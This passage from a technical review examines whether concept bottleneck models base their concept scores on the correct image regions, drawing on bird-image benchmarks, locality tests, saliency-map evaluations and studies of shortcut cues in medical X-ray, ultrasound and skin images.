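The maps looked much the same for joint and independent training, so the diagnosis loss can't be the only cause. But this evidence is weak because it rests on a few pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

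In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned the same idea into a benchmark. They cropped each photograph to the bird and computed a map for each concept with Grad-CAM++, a widely used saliency method. They then centred a 90 × 90 pixel box on the map's highest point and counted a success if the annotated body part lay inside it. A model's score is its success rate on images that contain the concept, averaged over all concepts.

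A standard CBM scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on which of eight backbones it used, though it named 77% to 82% of the birds correctly. If the crops were 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these networks, the box covered about 16% of the image, and a peak placed at random would have succeeded at most about 16% of the time. On that assumption, the three vision transformer backbones did no better than chance (11.7% to 13.7%), and the convolutional networks did only a little better.

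A low score could mean that the model used the wrong region or that Grad-CAM++ produced a poor map. Huang and colleagues give one example that doesn't depend on a map. A CBM gave the concept "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they erased the bird's head.

They blamed average pooling and built a CBM without it. Their model compares every cell of the feature grid with 2,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, keeps the best match for each, and predicts the concepts from those matches. Two extra losses keep the deep feature grid aligned with the image, and a third draws concepts about the same body part towards the same place and pushes other concepts apart. This raised the localisation score to between 42.4% and 70.5% without reducing accuracy. Training used no part locations, although the third loss requires knowing which concepts share a body part.

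The comparison is not quite fair, because the new model's maps come from its own prototypes and the older models' maps come from Grad-CAM++. In a more convincing experiment, Huang and colleagues blanked out the relevant body part, and concept accuracy fell more for the full model than for a version without the extra losses. This suggests that the extra losses affected what the scores depended on as well as how the maps looked.

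### Three ways of changing the image

Raman and colleagues tested locality directly, without saliency maps, by altering an image and measuring how much each concept score gⱼ changed. Each of their three measures uses a different kind of alteration.

The strictest test uses drawings with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. Every position has two concepts, "is triangle" and "is square". The shapes are independent, so a model can't use the shape at one position to predict the shape at another, unlike in the theorem on correlated concepts.

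For each concept, a search algorithm looks for the most damaging change to the pixels outside the concept's own region Rⱼ. The measure averages the resulting changes over the k concepts:

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all images x′ that match x on Rⱼ(x).

A model that respects locality would score 0. Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, all of which predicted every concept perfectly. Even so, every network scored at least 0.4, and those with seven layers scored above 0.9. (They call the measure "locality leakage", but it concerns pixels outside the concept's region, and not information about the diagnosis.)

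Deeper networks did worse even when the networks had the same number of parameters or the same receptive field. This may apply only to convolutional networks, because in fully connected networks with 15 units per layer the measure was 0.97 with one layer, 0.57 with two and 0.74 with three. Changes to training helped little. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the measure to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds such damaging images to the training data, left it between 0.6 and 0.9.

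The same experiment supports the earlier point that leakage tests can miss misplaced evidence. Two existing measures of how much information concept scores carry about other concepts stayed nearly constant across these networks (0.05 to 0.10 for one, 0.41 to 0.47 for the other), and neither indicated a problem.

The practical importance of the adversarial result is less clear. The search can produce images that no camera would take, and neural networks in general are easy to fool this way. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by penalising large changes, and they still found small ones that shifted a score by nearly the maximum. But a network that can respond to pixels outside the region may rarely do so on ordinary images.

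The second measure stays with real images. It replaces x with another image from the dataset that has the same true value for concept j, and takes the largest difference between the two scores:

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all dataset images x′ with cⱼ(x′) = cⱼ(x).

Training on more varied combinations of concepts lowered this measure. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on both birds and everyday scenes. Training on fewer combinations also meant training on fewer images, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

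This measure also depends less on location than its name, "locality intervention", suggests. The formula fixes the concept's label but allows the pixels inside the concept's region to change. If a model gives a sharp red wing a score of 0.95 and a blurred one 0.80, the difference counts against the model, even if both scores depend only on the wing.

The third measure is the easiest to interpret. It blacks out part of the image and checks how the score for concept j responds. The score should change when the mask hides the region where concept j is visible, and stay the same when it hides another concept's region that doesn't overlap with it. For birds, the mask covers the area around a body part's marked point. The everyday scenes come from COCO, a dataset of photographs with boxes drawn around objects, and the mask covers the box around an object such as a bowl or a spoon.

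The table gives the average change in concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector and a score, and passes the vectors to its label predictor. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) also uses vectors but treats each one as uncertain. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and needs no concept labels.

| Images | Model | Adversarial change | Concept's own region masked | Another region masked |
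|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
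| Scenes | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird images, hiding the body part a concept describes changed the concept's score hardly more than hiding a different part. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change the prediction of tail colour. Raman and colleagues tried tail masks with radii of up to 30% of the image width, and even the large masks had little effect on confident predictions. They conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the rest of the bird.

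The black patch itself could cause part of the effect, because it is unlike anything in the training photographs and might disturb every score a little. Masks filled with the average colour gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Either way, the scores are not specific to the parts they are supposed to describe.

### The measures disagree

Oddly, the seven-layer CBM in the first row of the table has the worst possible adversarial result on the shapes but an almost ideal masking result. Suppose a model scores each concept 0 or 1, and half the positions hold triangles. If it loses all information about one position, it must give a fixed score v for "is triangle" there. The score then changes by 1 − v for a triangle and by v for a square, which averages to 0.5 whatever v is. A perfectly local model would therefore produce 0.500 and 0 in the masking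 test, and this one produced 0.500 and 0.052.

On recognisable drawings, even with a piece missing, the model's scores follow the right shape. Other pixels can still change the scores, but only when an algorithm searches for a disturbance that does so. The two results are compatible, but a researcher who ran only one of the tests would form a very different view of the model.

The CEM resists the adversarial search better than the CBM but does worse on the masking test. Hiding the wrong shape changes its scores almost as much as hiding the right one (0.355 and 0.380). Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs, arguing that they represent concepts better, but their own masking results on the shapes suggest the opposite.

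A small change under the irrelevant mask is not by itself evidence of locality. The ProbCBM's bird scores move by only 0.007 when a wrong part is masked, but they move by almost the same amount, 0.008, when the right part is masked. The difference between the two changes is more informative. It also seems more relevant to a clinical model than the adversarial result, because clinicians will give the model real scans with ordinary variation, not images built to deceive it.

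The CBM shows a clearer gap on the everyday scenes than on the birds. One likely reason is that concept labels in COCO are made differently from the usual labels for CUB. In COCO, a photograph has the label "bowl" because someone drew a box around a bowl in it.

### Labels for a species and labels for a photograph

When Koh and colleagues prepared CUB for their original CBM, they kept 112 of the attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. They did this to remove noise, since a single online worker had labelled each photograph. As a result, a photograph can have a label for tail colour even when the tail is hidden.

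*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) compared these species-level labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were most certain of raised agreement to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had seen the concept but the species-level label was "absent". This can happen when, for example, only one sex has the marking.

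A concept predictor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The standard CBM in the audit scored 94.8%, which it can only have done by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. In the extreme case, a model could achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its 112 labels, without examining the bird's wings or beak.

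Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts alone identify a bird. They trained several classifiers on the true concept labels for each photograph, and the best named the right species 37.5% of the time. The standard CBM reached 72.6%. Some or all of the other 35 points may still be legitimate, because the labels are noisy and a model can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records. They treat 37% as the centre of a "reference band", not as a ceiling.

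### Smaller receptive fields carry less species information

To find where the additional information came from, Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each cell depends only on a small square patch of the image. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224-pixel-wide square image. The model uses the highest value on each concept map as the concept score, so anyone can trace a score to the patch that produced it.

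They trained these models on the concept labels alone, with no species labels. They then fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the trained models' concept scores. The probe's accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain.

| Backbone | Patch behind each cell | Concept accuracy | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
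| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The species information fell steeply as the patches shrank. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from visual context beyond a local patch. This experiment directly supports the argument that a large receptive field lets a score depend on the wrong region. It also shows that the problem doesn't depend on the diagnosis loss, because these models were trained without one.

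However, when Saralajew and colleagues added a diagnosis loss based on species labels to the training of BagNet-33, concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%. The concept scores became more useful for identifying the species but less accurate as descriptions of the bird, as expected from the joint gradient.

Two other design choices affected accuracy. Giving each concept its own set of features, instead of sharing one set among all concepts, improved concept accuracy from 77.2% to 90.4% for BagNet-33. The second choice was how the model computes concept scores. In a standard CBM, a score grows with the overall strength of the image features as well as with their match to the concept, so a strong response can raise many concept scores at once. Removing the effect of feature strength from a standard CBM hardly changed its concept accuracy but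 cut its species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of settings, and replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the receptive field. They therefore describe the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes.

Concept accuracy also fell along with the species information. Each species has its own combination of the 112 labels, so concept scores that match these labels more accurately also identify the species better. Some of the drop from 72% to 16% must therefore reflect less accurate concept scores. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, for example.

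The comparison with the reference band is also loose. BagNet-33 reached 43% with species labels and 25% with labels for each photograph, and Saralajew and colleagues place both figures within a band around 37%. They don't say how wide the band is, and it is hard to count 25% as agreement when it is 12 points below the centre.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Raman and colleagues, who found that depth mattered more than the receptive field, but the two groups measured different things. Raman and colleagues searched for damaging pixels in drawings of independent shapes, where a wide receptive field offers little advantage because the rest of the image contains no useful clues. The other group measured species information in photographs, where almost everything about a bird is correlated.

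### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Small patches limit the area of the image that a score can depend on, but they don't determine which patch the score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest cell for each concept lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They trained BagNet-33 once with species labels and once with labels for each photograph, both times without using the part locations.

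| Body region of the concept | Correct location, species labels | Correct location, labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the model usually located head concepts correctly and other concepts incorrectly, often placing them on the head too. A bird's head is very distinctive, and under this labelling any feature that identifies the species also reveals the colour of the belly.

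With labels for each photograph, the bird's head predicted the other concepts less reliably, and the scores moved towards the right parts. Over all concepts, though, the share in the right place rose only from 0.42 to 0.48, because the gains on the body and wings came with a loss on the head. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the peak lay closer to the correct part. It did 56.9% of the time with photograph labels and 51.9% with species labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

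These figures cover only cases where the concept was present, the annotator was reasonably certain, the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept. They don't show where the evidence comes from when a model reports a concept that isn't there, the error a clinician would most want to understand.

Training on labels for each photograph also made the local model's concept predictions less accurate. When Saralajew and colleagues compared the predictions with what annotators saw in each photograph, the version trained on species labels was right 80.0% of the time, and the version trained on the photograph labels themselves was right 74.8% of the time. The majority vote behind the species labels does seem to remove noise, as Koh and colleagues intended. But the version trained on species labels relied on worse parts of the image, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would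 have chosen the less faithful model.

### Blurring the evidence

Even when the patch is small, a peak in the right place is only indirect evidence of what a score depends on. Saralajew and colleagues therefore blurred the body part for each concept and measured how far the score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part. They ran the test on BagNet-33 with species labels and on a CEM.

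| | BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the right part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Amount by which this exceeds a random blur | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Amount by which this exceeds blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The CEM's concept scores hardly changed. Blurring the relevant part lowered them by 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by about 0.031. Raman and colleagues found very similar drops of 0.035 and 0.034 with black masks, though the two groups averaged over different sets of concepts.

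Yet the CEM predicted a different species after the blur in almost a fifth of the cases. This was possible because its label predictor uses the concept vectors, which contain more information than the scores. A probe given only the CEM's scores classified 69.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap was wider with photograph labels, at 52.2% compared with 67.5%. Because the concept scores barely changed after the blur, a person reading them would find no explanation for the new prediction.

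BagNet-33 reacted much more strongly but not very specifically, since blurring an *unrelated* part still lowered the score by about 0.28 (third row of the table). Much of this came from the head concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the correct part lowered the scores for the other concepts by only 0.135.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that the two columns are not directly comparable. The models have different backbones, only BagNet-33 received photographs cropped to the bird, and the score scales differ. A fall of 0.437 is about a fifth of BagNet-33's range, so the difference between the models is smaller than it appears, though still large. Probabilities can also change very little when the evidence changes. If the score before the sigmoid drops from 6 to 4, the probability only moves from 0.998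 to 0.982. Comparing the right part with the controls within each column avoids most of these problems, and the CEM does poorly on that comparison too.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that misplaced evidence should make a person's corrections to concepts less useful. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of species. A person who inspects the beak and changes the score is then supplying a number with a different meaning. This is plausible, but the audit tests only whether the evidence is misplaced, not what happens when a person corrects a concept.

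### What synthetic robots add

Skirzyński and colleagues address imperfect labels by generating data from rules they know. One of their benchmarks contains 7,680 cartoon robots, which a model has to sort into two types by features such as the shape of the head, feet and ears. The researchers choose how these features determine the type, how often each combination appears and which concepts the model learns, all of which would be fixed in a real dataset.

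The main experiments examine missing concepts, leakage and corrections, not where in the image a score comes from. They are still relevant because they show how much corrections help when the model has the right concepts. With the correct list of concepts, a CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after a program had corrected every concept, compared with 88% for a standard network. With a list that lacked some foot shapes, the corrected CBM reached only 85.7%, because corrections can't supply concepts that the model doesn't have.

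In another experiment, CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, supplied the concept labels instead of people. Inserting the true concept values then *lowered* a CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by rounding each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no yes-or-no answer had changed, so the label predictor must have been using information in the exact scores.

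In the second benchmark, the model classifies Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each has an exact region. The CBM for this task pools features over each row, column and block separately, so the layout of the puzzle determines which features are used to predict each concept. This is easy on a Sudoku board because the regions are always in the same place, but a breast lump can appear anywhere and at any size.

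The robot images could allow more precise location tests than CUB does. Because a program draws every part, a researcher could know exactly which pixels belong to a foot and could choose how strongly feet and ears are correlated. Raman and colleagues' drawings offer this control for triangles and squares, but not for a task with several kinds of parts.

### From birds to medical images

A model can predict every concept correctly and still fail a test of location, as the networks trained on shapes did. High concept accuracy on a medical dataset therefore doesn't show where in the image the evidence came from. The influence of the concept labels should also extend to medical models, which gives a way to judge which of them are most at risk.

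Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' method for skin lesions learns from how often each concept occurs in each class, which makes it the closest medical equivalent to using species labels. BrEaST has separate labels for each lesion, and the knee X-rays are also labeled individually, so both are more like CUB's labels for each photograph.

Medical diagnoses also reveal much less about the concepts than bird species do. A bird's species determines all 112 labels, but most of a lump's description is still unknown after it is identified as malignant. Most of the cancers in BrEaST lack a spiculated margin, for example, so a model can't predict that concept accurately just by recognising cancer. Models should therefore be less likely to rely on a single revealing feature than they were with the birds, at least when each image has its own labels.

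The size of the effects is harder to generalize to medical images. A 34-pixel tolerance can separate a bird's head from its tail because they are far apart, but most of the concepts in an ultrasound image describe the same lump. Small patches would also reduce accuracy more in ultrasound, because a patch 33 pixels wide can show a spicule but not the orientation of a lump 100 pixels across.

Blacking out part of an image to test a model needs more care in ultrasound than in bird photographs, where a black patch is obviously artificial. In ultrasound, a dark area inside a lump suggests fluid, and one underneath it looks like posterior shadowing. Masking those regions could therefore create the concept the researcher was trying to remove, and the model would be right to change its score.

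The adversarial test transfers worst to medical images. It works for the shapes because each concept includes a position, so a square on the right should never affect "triangle on the left". "Spiculated margin" doesn't include a position, so if the search drew a second, spiculated lump elsewhere in the scan, a good model should raise its score for that concept, but the measure would count that as a failure.

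The head problem would probably also be harder to notice in medicine. When a model judged a bird's belly from its head, its map visibly peaked in the wrong place. The most revealing feature of a breast lump is probably its margin, which lies on the lump itself. A model that judged the echo pattern from the margin would still produce a map that peaked on the lesion, so it would probably pass a check against the lesion mask.

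## Evidence of misplaced reliance in medical images

Most of the medical evidence concerns classifiers without a concept layer. It shows which irrelevant cues hospital images contain and how badly a model can fail when it depends on them. Researchers have tested CBMs for the same faults much less often, and partly with heatmaps, which can be wrong.

### Shortcuts in ordinary classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such systems relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* gives text markers and artefacts at the image border as examples of these features.

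DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers collected the images. If the positive images come from one group of hospitals and the negative ones from another, anything that differs between the hospitals also predicts the label. They add that a good result on outside data doesn't prove that a model uses real pathology, since the outside hospital might, for example, mark or position its sickest patients in the same way.

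Some of these cues are properties of the whole image rather than of one region. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for COVID-19. A model could therefore use only the lung region and still base its predictions on differences in machines or settings.

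Other cues are closely related to the disease. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier whose training images show a drain in every case of pneumothorax, so it can succeed by detecting the drain. Such a model would be least reliable for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

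*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a related problem in a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text. When the model classified CheXpert X-rays as normal or abnormal, one of the top concepts it used was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, both signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

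In skin photographs, the cues include rulers, plasters and reflections. *ICON decomposition* (2026) examines a skin cancer dataset in which 260 images contain a ruler. The correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.18, presumably because doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that worries them. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the label, and doesn't by itself show that a model uses the ruler.

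To measure how much such cues can matter, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built ten datasets with a deliberate confounder, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions. In one, the confounder is whether the patient was standing or lying down. In training, all positive images come from one group and all negative images from the other. In testing, the pairing is reversed, so a model that learned the confounder gets the answer wrong.

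The performance of ordinary models fell by more than 63% on average. Even a model that began at 100% would therefore end at 37% or lower, which is worse than guessing if the two classes are equally common. This is clear evidence that the models relied on the confounder. However, real confounders are rarely this perfect, so the fall is closer to a worst case than to what a hospital should expect.

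In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and selected 37 for detailed analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They report that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor mention them. The absence of a reported shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

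### How a chest drain could enter a concept score

A CBM could learn the same shortcut inside one of its concepts. Suppose it diagnoses pneumothorax partly from "visible lung edge", the thin white line where a collapsed lung ends. In the training images, a drain is present whenever the lung edge is visible, and never otherwise. Let the pooled concept score be

s = −2 + a · (drain) + b · (lung edge),

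where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Model A relies mainly on the drain (a = 3.5, b = 1), and model B relies mainly on the lung edge (a = 1, b = 3.5). The table gives the probability of "visible lung edge" after a sigmoid. All the numbers are invented.

| Patient | Lung edge | Drain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | No | No | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 0.92 |
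| Collapsed lung, not yet treated | Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | No | Yes | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The training set contains only the first two kinds of patient. Models A and B give each of these patients the same score, so their concept losses are equal and training does not favor model B. Training may well produce model A, since a drain is a thick, bright tube and the edge of a lung can be very faint.

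Suppose a radiologist checks model A's explanation for the second patient. The model gives a probability of 0.92 for a visible lung edge, and she can see the edge herself. The concept map probably looks right too, because the drain enters the same side of the chest as the trapped air. The finding, its score and its location are all correct.

Adding a separate concept for medical devices might not help. CheXpert has one, "support devices", and a CBM could give it a weight of zero in the diagnosis. A reader would then conclude that the model ignores devices, even though the drain would still affect the diagnosis through the lung edge score.

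The fault appears only with the third and fourth patients. Model A misses the third patient's lung edge (0.27) and reports a lung edge in the fourth patient where there is none (0.82). A radiologist who reads every image carefully would correct both scores. But if the hospital uses the model to decide which images she reads first, the third patient, who is untreated, could wait longer.

### Playing cards and chest X-rays

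Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that better training data can prevent this kind of confusion without location labels. They attribute the poor results on bird images to the species-level concept labels, and think a CBM will find the right part of the image if the labels are accurate and the concepts appear in many different combinations.

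They first tested this on computer-generated images of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the cards, and the task is to name the poker hand. There are three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images:

- In "random cards", any three of the 52 cards can appear together.
- In "poker cards", the hands are equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others.
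- In "class-level poker cards", each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, and only 11 cards appear in total.

Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the evidence for each concept. LRP works backwards through the network from the concept score, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it until it reaches the pixels. Each pixel gets positive relevance (evidence for the concept) or negative relevance (evidence against it). They then calculated how much of the relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one.

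For random cards and poker cards, the correct card received 70% to 80% of the CBM's positive relevance for most concepts. In an ordinary network without concept training, it received only 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would produce. The poker cards were correlated and the CBM still separated them, so concepts don't have to be fully independent.

With class-level cards, the model assigned little relevance to the correct location for most concepts. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the training images which was which. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the few cards it located correctly. Yet concept accuracy was 99.9% or higher on all three datasets, and the class-level models had the highest accuracy.

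The second test used CheXpert, with 13 findings as concepts and "no finding" as the task. Furby and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM as the attribution method, which combines a coarse heatmap with a finer map of individual pixels, and compared its maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. They also made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only the most common combination of three, four or five findings.

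The class-level models produced nearly the same map for every finding that was present. With separate labels for each image, the maps differed between findings, but only some fell within the radiologists' outlines. In one example, the map for "support devices" missed the device completely. At most, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the outlines cover. If an outline covered 30% of the X-ray, a map that spread its relevance evenly would score 30%. It is more worrying that the shares of positive and negative relevance inside the outlines were almost the same. On the cards, a clear difference between them was part of the evidence that the model had found the right place.

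The card results are good evidence that varied combinations can be enough when the images are simple and the labels are perfect. The X-ray results support only the weaker claim that fixed combinations make the maps less specific. Even this comparison is uneven, because the full dataset has 223,414 training images and the smallest class-level version has 636.

CheXpert's labels are also less accurate than the argument requires. A program extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy labels, missing labels and subjective concepts among the dataset's problems. Cleaner labels might have produced better maps.

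The harder problem is that researchers cannot control which findings occur together in patients. Heart failure, for example, can cause an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them together. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) treats such dependencies between diseases and their visible signs as something a model should represent. Furby and colleagues allow correlations that the designer intends, but a medically real correlation still lets a model predict one finding from the evidence for another.

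Varying the concepts also doesn't stop a model from relying on cues that aren't concepts. The backgrounds of the card images were random, so nothing outside the cards could predict which cards were present, but this may not be true of hospital images. In the drain example, mixing pneumothorax with other lung diseases would leave models A and B tied as long as every pneumothorax came with a drain. Adding patients with an untreated pneumothorax would separate them, since the concept loss for each of these patients would be 1.31 for model A (−ln 0.27) and 0.20 for model B. This requires no lesion outlines, but someone must first suspect that a model is relying on the drain.

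### Shortcut tests of medical CBMs

Recent tests of medical CBMs mostly check whether the diagnosis depends on a shortcut, not where each concept score comes from. An exception is the baseline in Tonmoy and colleagues' breast ultrasound experiment, which used no lesion masks. One of the most direct shortcut tests is in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), which used skin photographs from the public ISIC collection with seven known artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. The data splits were designed to expose models that rely on these artefacts.

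The model was a post-hoc CBM, which obtains its concept scores from an existing network instead of learning them from labelled images. The network was BioMedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions. The concept list combined general texture words with eight concepts from earlier work.

The model's AUROC was 39.3% (± 3.7 over three training runs). This is below chance, so the model ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. One would expect this if the model had learned artefacts whose correlation with malignancy was reversed in the test images.

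A language model then picked out the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis, and Enouen and Galhotra deleted them. The average AUROC hardly changed, at 41.7%, though it varied widely between runs (± 16.9). They warn that the remaining concepts can still carry information from the deleted ones, as the lung edge score carried information about the drain. In a parallel test on birds, they deleted background concepts such as "beach" and "lake" and refitted the classifier, which then used "sea" and "water" instead.

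Judging concepts by name is also unreliable. If a texture concept such as "lined" responded to the marks on a ruler, a reader couldn't tell from its name. When computer science students flagged suspicious text concepts in bird images and in images of cats and dogs, their average agreement was about 50%.

Enouen and Galhotra's full method, which reweights and alters the training images, raised the AUROC on skin lesions to 58.0% (± 11.6), still not far above chance. It retrained only the final linear layer, so the concept scores still responded to the same things in the images as before. The experiment shows that a medical CBM can fail because of artefacts and that its concept names may not be enough to correct the failure. But the exact figures should be given little weight, because there were only three runs and one half of the method lowered the AUROC to 18.6% when used alone.

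CBMs did much better on Yang and colleagues' confounded datasets. Their model, KnoBo, beat ordinary fine-tuned models on the reversed test images by 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin lesions. If all their figures are percentage points, KnoBo recovered about half of what the ordinary models had lost.

KnoBo learns its concepts from separate data. A language model first uses textbooks or research papers to collect medical questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung). It then answers each question yes or no for another set of images, using their clinical reports. A simple classifier learns to predict each answer from the image. Only the last layer, which combines the concepts into a diagnosis, learns from the confounded data.

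A penalty also keeps the weights in that layer close to medical expectations. A language model assigns each weight w an expected sign, +1 or −1, and the penalty is the average of |tanh(w) − expected sign|. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 and a weight of −1 adds 1.76. The model therefore treats a sign of disease as a sign of health only if the confounded data strongly supports doing so.

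Both groups kept their concept scores separate from the confounded labels, so that separation alone can't explain why one CBM did so much better. The vocabulary may matter, because a texture word can describe a ruler as well as a mole, while Yang and colleagues trained their concept classifiers to detect clinical findings. But the datasets and confounders also differ, and neither group tested the other's model.

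KnoBo's protection is also limited, because it works only when the confounder in the diagnostic data is absent from the data used to learn the concepts. If the reports that mention pneumothorax also came mostly from patients with drains, the concept classifier could learn to detect the drain instead, even before training on the diagnostic data. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a similar risk for its own CBM, which learns to imitate an existing classifier. If that classifier relies on a shortcut, a bottleneck that imitates it well may reproduce the shortcut instead of exposing it.

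### How far to trust a saliency map

The evidence from Furby and colleagues depends on saliency maps, so it is only as reliable as those maps. Saporta and colleagues published the best-known benchmark for chest X-rays in 2022 and supplied the radiologists' outlines that Furby and colleagues later used. They tested seven saliency methods on several networks. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

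This result may mean that the networks used the wrong parts of the X-rays, or that the methods drew poor maps of networks that used the right parts. Comparing the maps with a radiologist's outline can't show which is true, because it measures plausibility.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* keeps only the part of an X-ray that a saliency map ranks highest and checks how well the network can still make its prediction. Repeating this for larger and larger fractions of the image gives a curve, and a larger area under the curve means that the map gave high ranks to pixels the network could use. For comparison, the test includes a map that ranks the pixels at random.

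| Map | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random | 0.683 |
| SmoothGrad integrated gradients | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Grad-CAM, which matched the radiologists best in the earlier benchmark, did worse here than random pixels. So did Grad-CAM++, which Huang and colleagues used to judge standard CBMs on birds. These maps may still be useful, since their heatmaps looked more focused to the researchers, who recommend caution with the measure itself. Random pixels come from all over the chest, so they may preserve its general appearance better than one compact patch does. Still, a map can agree with a radiologist without identifying the pixels that the network's prediction depends on.

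The playing cards offer a clearer example of a misleading map. For one CBM, LRP placed the positive relevance for every concept on the correct card. A variant of integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of small changes as a blank image turns into the real one, highlighted a different card for the king of hearts concept. Both methods were applied to the same model and image, so at least one map was misleading.

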